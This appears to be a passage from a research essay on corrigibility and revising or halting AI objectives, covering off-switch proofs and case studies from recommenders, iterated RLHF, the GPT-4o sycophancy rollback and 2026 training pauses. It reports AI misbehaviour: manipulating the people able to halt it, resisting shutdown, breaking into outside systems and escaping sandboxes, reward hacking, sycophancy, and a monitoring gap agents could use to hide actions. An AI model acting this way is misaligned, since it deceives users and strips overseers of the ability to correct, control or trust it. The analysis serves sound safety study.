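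His solution gives the agent five objectives in order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. In the off-switch example, task values range from −10 to 10, so if the task has a weight of 0.01, it can change the sum by at most 0.2. Waiting scores +1 on deference and acting scores −1, so if deference has a weight of 1, choosing to act lowers that part of the sum by 2.

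The agent therefore waits regardless of what it believes about the action or the person. This avoids Carey's problem of wrong beliefs and the odd effects of information that Garber and colleagues found. However, the agent also waits for someone who decides by tossing a coin, which yields 1 instead of 2. Nayebi rewards deference directly, whereas the agent in the original game defers because doing so helps the person.

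Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. Using Carey and Everitt's theorem, he shows that the person benefits if they are vigilant and shutdown isn't harmful.

The design treats revision differently from a halt. One proposed side-effect penalty discourages the agent from changing its own objectives or getting the person to change them. This would deter an agent from lobbying for an easier task, but it may also deter useful warnings, such as a report of falling well-being that would lead the designer to change the objective. Under Nayebi's definitions, saying nothing counts as truthful, because only false statements lower the truthfulness score. Avoiding side effects also ranks above the task, so the agent may do better by saying nothing.

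Nayebi extends the result to many rounds and to objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. The probability that it ever acts without approval, lies or causes a forbidden side effect is at most a constant times the total error, multiplied by

1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾,

where T is the number of rounds and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, this sum is about 171 for 100 rounds but about 2.3 million for 1,000. The bound is therefore informative about a long run only if the errors are minute. The accompanying guarantee of benefit is weaker still. As defined, it requires even the worst safe round to be worth as much as the best possible one.

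If an attacker has modified the agent, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi proves this by reduction from the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. It is feasible, however, to check whether the agent will misbehave within a limited number of steps. A person who reviews the agent regularly could therefore check at each review whether it will misbehave before the next, provided they have an accurate description of the agent and its environment.

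### Influence that breaks no rule

Clark argues that an agent with a settled goal gains from anything that makes people less likely to use their power to override it. An agent concerned for human welfare would not kill people, but it could still win over the few who hold that power.

Suppose ten people can halt an agent whose goal is the total welfare of a million. Even if the agent manipulated those ten and ruined their lives, total welfare would fall by only one part in 100,000. The manipulation would still serve the agent's goal if freedom from interference let it raise total welfare by more than that. This conclusion depends on welfare simply adding up across people, the harm affecting only those ten, and the agent seeing no value in being corrected.

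An agent that expected to make mistakes would reject the last assumption. In the off-switch example, a perfect judge is worth 4 for every action the agent considers. If those actions affect everyone, the loss from silencing the judge also falls on everyone, so manipulation is no longer a small harm just because few people are at the switch. Clark accepts this reply, so the question is again whether the agent doubts itself.

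Language models have resisted shutdown or a change of objective in some tests but not in others. Clark considers it an open question whether the most capable models represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

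## Revision and halting in real systems

In the cases companies have documented, people could change a system's objective or stop the system once they decided to, but they had more trouble noticing that they should. Recommenders are the closest real match to the revision scheme, because a platform keeps its users and content when its ranking software gets a new objective.

### YouTube's changes of objective

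YouTube's recommender once relied on clicks as a sign that viewers wanted a video. In a post about the system, YouTube explains that it learned in 2011 that clicks could be misleading. Someone looking for Wimbledon match highlights might click on several videos with promising titles and find a fan talking in a bedroom each time before reaching the footage. In 2012 YouTube added watch time, which measures how long people spend on each video.

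Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change because it thought viewers would get more value, so it accepted a loss on the old proxy objective in return for something that objective had left out. It is harder to establish whether viewers gained. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), summarising a workshop with people from seven large platforms in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that the switch increased retention, meaning that more people kept using YouTube. The YouTube post they appear to rely on doesn't give this result. Higher retention also wouldn't show that viewers gained, because people can keep returning to a service that does them little good.

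Watch time was also an incomplete measure, since people can stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos they rate four or five. Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts their ratings. Cunningham and colleagues report that one unnamed platform at the workshop found a correlation of only about 0.2 between such predictions and real answers. That is weak for a single viewer, though averages over many viewers may be more accurate.

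*Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) dates YouTube's move towards satisfaction to around 2015, while a YouTube spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) gave 2016. YouTube had therefore used watch time for three or four years before making this correction. More recently, a YouTube director told an interviewer that the aim was long-term value to users and that no single metric indicates it well (PPC Land).

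Each new objective also changed what other people did. After YouTube switched to watch time, it heard from some creators who had shortened their videos to get recommended more and from others who had lengthened theirs. It told both groups that changing the length wouldn't work. The attribute model leaves out such reactions, and *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* concludes from Facebook's history that engineers have little control over the eventual result.

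### Facebook's switch to interactions

Facebook's ranking software originally optimised for clicks, likes, comments and total time on the site. In December 2017, Facebook's *Hard Questions* discussed research suggesting that reading about others on social media might lead users to compare themselves unfavourably, whereas exchanging messages and comments with close friends was linked to better well-being. Soon afterwards, according to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics*, Facebook began to talk publicly about "meaningful social interactions" and made a measure of them its feed's objective.

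The company compared the new ranking with the old one, which it kept for a separate group of users. In a 2018 test, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the changes and a group that had gone without them for six months. Measures of whether the feed seemed relevant, or showed people who mattered to the user, barely changed.

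The interaction measure also had a familiar flaw: people comment on posts that make them furious as well as on those they enjoy. A former Facebook employee writes on the blog of Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, that the experiments that raised interactions most also tended to boost low-quality content most. This is one insider's recollection on a vendor's site, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 internal Facebook analysis with a similar finding, that the posts with the highest predicted engagement were more likely to be low quality.

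In 2021, about three years after adopting the interaction objective, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. A narrower test in 2020 had given clearer results than the switch to that objective. For 15 days, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would probably say they were worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

The workshop participants had also seen that platforms can reduce a particular bad experience, such as unwanted contact from strangers, but that changes to ranking usually move well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, too little for most experiments to detect. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on these outcomes, because an experiment on individual users misses changes that reach everyone, such as publishers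 producing different material. A designer who cares about community well-being may therefore learn almost nothing about it, even from frequent reviews.

### Slow effects and switching the ranking off

Even an effect that a platform can measure may reverse over time. In 2015, YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. If YouTube had halted the change at the first visible loss, it would have withdrawn an improvement.

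Facebook removed some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users, including those that demote clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more items. After two years they were less active. Platforms typically test a change for one or two weeks before they decide whether to launch it. Removing the quality measures would probably have looked like a good idea at that point, because the review would have come too early to detect the later drop in activity.

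Halting is less drastic for a recommender than for most agents, because a platform can fall back on showing posts in chronological order. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram tested a mostly chronological feed on some users for three months. These users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, which isn't obviously bad for them. But the share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The usual ranking included quality measures as well as predictions of engagement, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

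### Refreshing a reward model during training

Developers of language models revise the objective when they retrain a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons which answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Its answers gradually drift away from the ones people compared, and the scores become less reliable. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the latest answers, retrain the reward model, and train the language model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) traces the approach to Bai and colleagues, who used it in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable for high-scoring answers, where they had little data. Iterated RLHF has since become common.

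Wolf and colleagues studied four rounds of this process under controlled conditions. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge in place of people and treated its score as true utility. In each round, the judge compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on these comparisons, and then trained a 410-million-parameter language model against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times with different random seeds.

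A single round led to severe overoptimisation. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, to track in units called nats how far the language model had moved from its original behaviour. Beyond about 200 nats, the true score fell below zero. After four rounds, the score was still positive at that distance, whether the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far, a sample of them, or only the newest. Using all of them worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, but training the reward model then takes more computation with every round.

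For most methods, the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Four rounds are too few to show whether it would disappear. Within each round, the gap between the judge's scores and the small model's scores widened again once the language model had moved far enough from the answers in the comparisons. A refreshed reward model was therefore reliable only over a limited range, and the same may be true of the repaired rewards.

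The model that each round started from made a large difference. Bai and colleagues had restarted from the original language model every round, and Wolf and colleagues also found this the most robust choice. As in the experiments on reward repair, though, a fresh start isn't strictly revision. When Wolf and colleagues let each round continue from the last round's model, as the protocol requires, the model overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, with an average true score at or below zero in rounds three and four. A model that restarted each round kept improving when the comparisons were sampled the same way.

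Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning the model had come to give much the same answers every time. A better objective can help little once the model no longer produces better answers to reward. They also tried starting each round from a blend of earlier and later models. This steadily improved the average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

The recommender could return to its earlier state after optimising a bad objective, but the language model couldn't, because optimisation had damaged the model itself. The experiment was also easier than real practice in one respect, because the simulated judge had fixed preferences and had access to everything it scored.

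### The GPT-4o rollback

A revision can also introduce the problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept the model from being sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

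OpenAI notes that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers, so the effect is like giving ad revenue too much weight in a recommender's objective.

Before the launch, a few expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but these didn't measure sycophancy. In trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI trusted those trials over its testers. But the trials also used thumbs ratings, which the model had been trained to earn. Such a model will tend to do well in these trials, so the result was weak evidence about anything the ratings miss.

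The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came a little over three days after the launch began, and the restoration was complete after about five.

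Changing the instructions was roughly a revision, but the protocol has no equivalent of restoring an earlier agent, which is often the best remedy available for software. Restoring one still doesn't undo the agent's effects on the world, including any decisions people made on the model's advice that weekend. Afterwards OpenAI committed to adding tests for sycophancy and to blocking a launch over poor behaviour even when its measurements look good.

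### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let each run resume once it judged that run safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

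Before resuming, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It also extended its monitoring, which had left out some training and research that used tools. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and refer suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. If both steps meet their time limits, the reaction time in the loss bound for halting is about an hour.

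These measures take computing power and time, which the protocol does not account for. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and further safety work had delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra by some weeks.

The evidence on what the pause achieved is mixed. OpenAI built a test in which a model facing very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pause. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, even though OpenAI had just tightened its network controls, and the company again halted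 training of its most capable models.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the second pause ended on 1 October, when training resumed. By then, OpenAI had barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models, told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the September incident to the 2nd, but Press Trust of India had earlier reported the 20th, so it isn't clear how quickly OpenAI reacted.

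On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. A one-hour reaction time would not have helped in that case, because the hour starts only when monitoring detects something. OpenAI says it has patched everything that affected its production safeguards, though the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

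### Anthropic's pauses, rollback and freeze

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside security tests of unreleased models that summer, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. For several weeks, it also stopped using its riskier training environments. A training environment combines a task with a way of rewarding the model for doing it, so withdrawing one removes part of the objective. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August with a new monitor, which Anthropic had adjusted to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Some environments stayed paused until a person could review them.

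In February, Anthropic discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also been adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic changed the training environments and resumed from a version that hadn't yet learned these habits.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month because it had been producing new ones faster than its checks could handle. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. So people sometimes need to halt their own revisions as well as the agent. In the revision scheme, each review gives the person another chance to improve the objective, but each new environment at Anthropic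 could introduce a mistake. More checks didn't always help, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

To find out how much harm such faults could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The model had done nothing as severe before this training, and neither had several models that Anthropic had released. Like the failed recoveries in iterated RLHF, this result suggests that a flawed objective can have lasting effects on an agent. If someone discovers the flaw late, restoring an earlier version of the agent may work better than giving the current one a better objective.

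### How long problems went unnoticed

Restoring an earlier version works best when people notice the problem quickly, but they have often been slow to notice. OpenAI needed about a week to trace the July intrusion to its own agents. It didn't learn until August that agents had got into an Australian government portal in June. Anthropic found its own incidents through an investigation it began after OpenAI had disclosed one. Anthropic detected a tendency to exploit rewards in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training.

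Since a review counts only for the harms it reveals, these delays were the effective review intervals, and they are long for a fast agent. An agent that takes one action a minute takes about 10,000 actions in a week and more than 80,000 in two months, compared with up to 60 within OpenAI's one-hour target.

The known delays may also be shorter than typical ones, because nobody can measure the delay for an undiscovered incident. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Much of this retrospective review began only after a serious incident, whereas the protocol calls for reviews at fixed intervals.

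The table compares the cases with five assumptions of the revision scheme:

- the state carries over when the objective changes;
- the agent accepts a revision or halt;
- the person has a full view of what matters to them;
- the agent can reverse earlier damage;
- halting costs nothing.

This section lists only the assumptions each case tests. The iterated RLHF experiments are the only cases in which everything could be observed, and they used a program in place of a person.

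| Case | Time taken to act | Response | Assumptions met | Assumptions not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks | noticed in 2011, acted in 2012 | revision | state carries over; agent accepts | full view |
| Facebook drops predicted comments and shares for political posts | about three years | revision | state carries over; agent accepts | full view; free halt |
| Iterated RLHF, continuing from the last model | fixed rounds of 6,000 steps | revision | state carries over; agent accepts; full view | reversible damage |
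| Iterated RLHF, restarting each round | fixed rounds of 6,000 steps | new objective and fresh start | agent accepts; full view | state carries over |
| GPT-4o update | three days to the first correction, five to the last | new instructions, then earlier version restored | agent accepts | full view; reversible damage |
| Claude Mythos Preview in training | three days of training lost | earlier version restored, environments changed | agent accepts | full view; state carries over |
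| OpenAI after the July intrusion | about a week to trace it | halt of two weeks, longer for the largest run | agent accepts | full view; free halt |
| OpenAI after the September incident | unclear | halt until 1 October | agent accepts | full view |
| Anthropic's riskier environments | investigated after OpenAI's disclosure | halt of several weeks, longer for some | agent accepts | full view |
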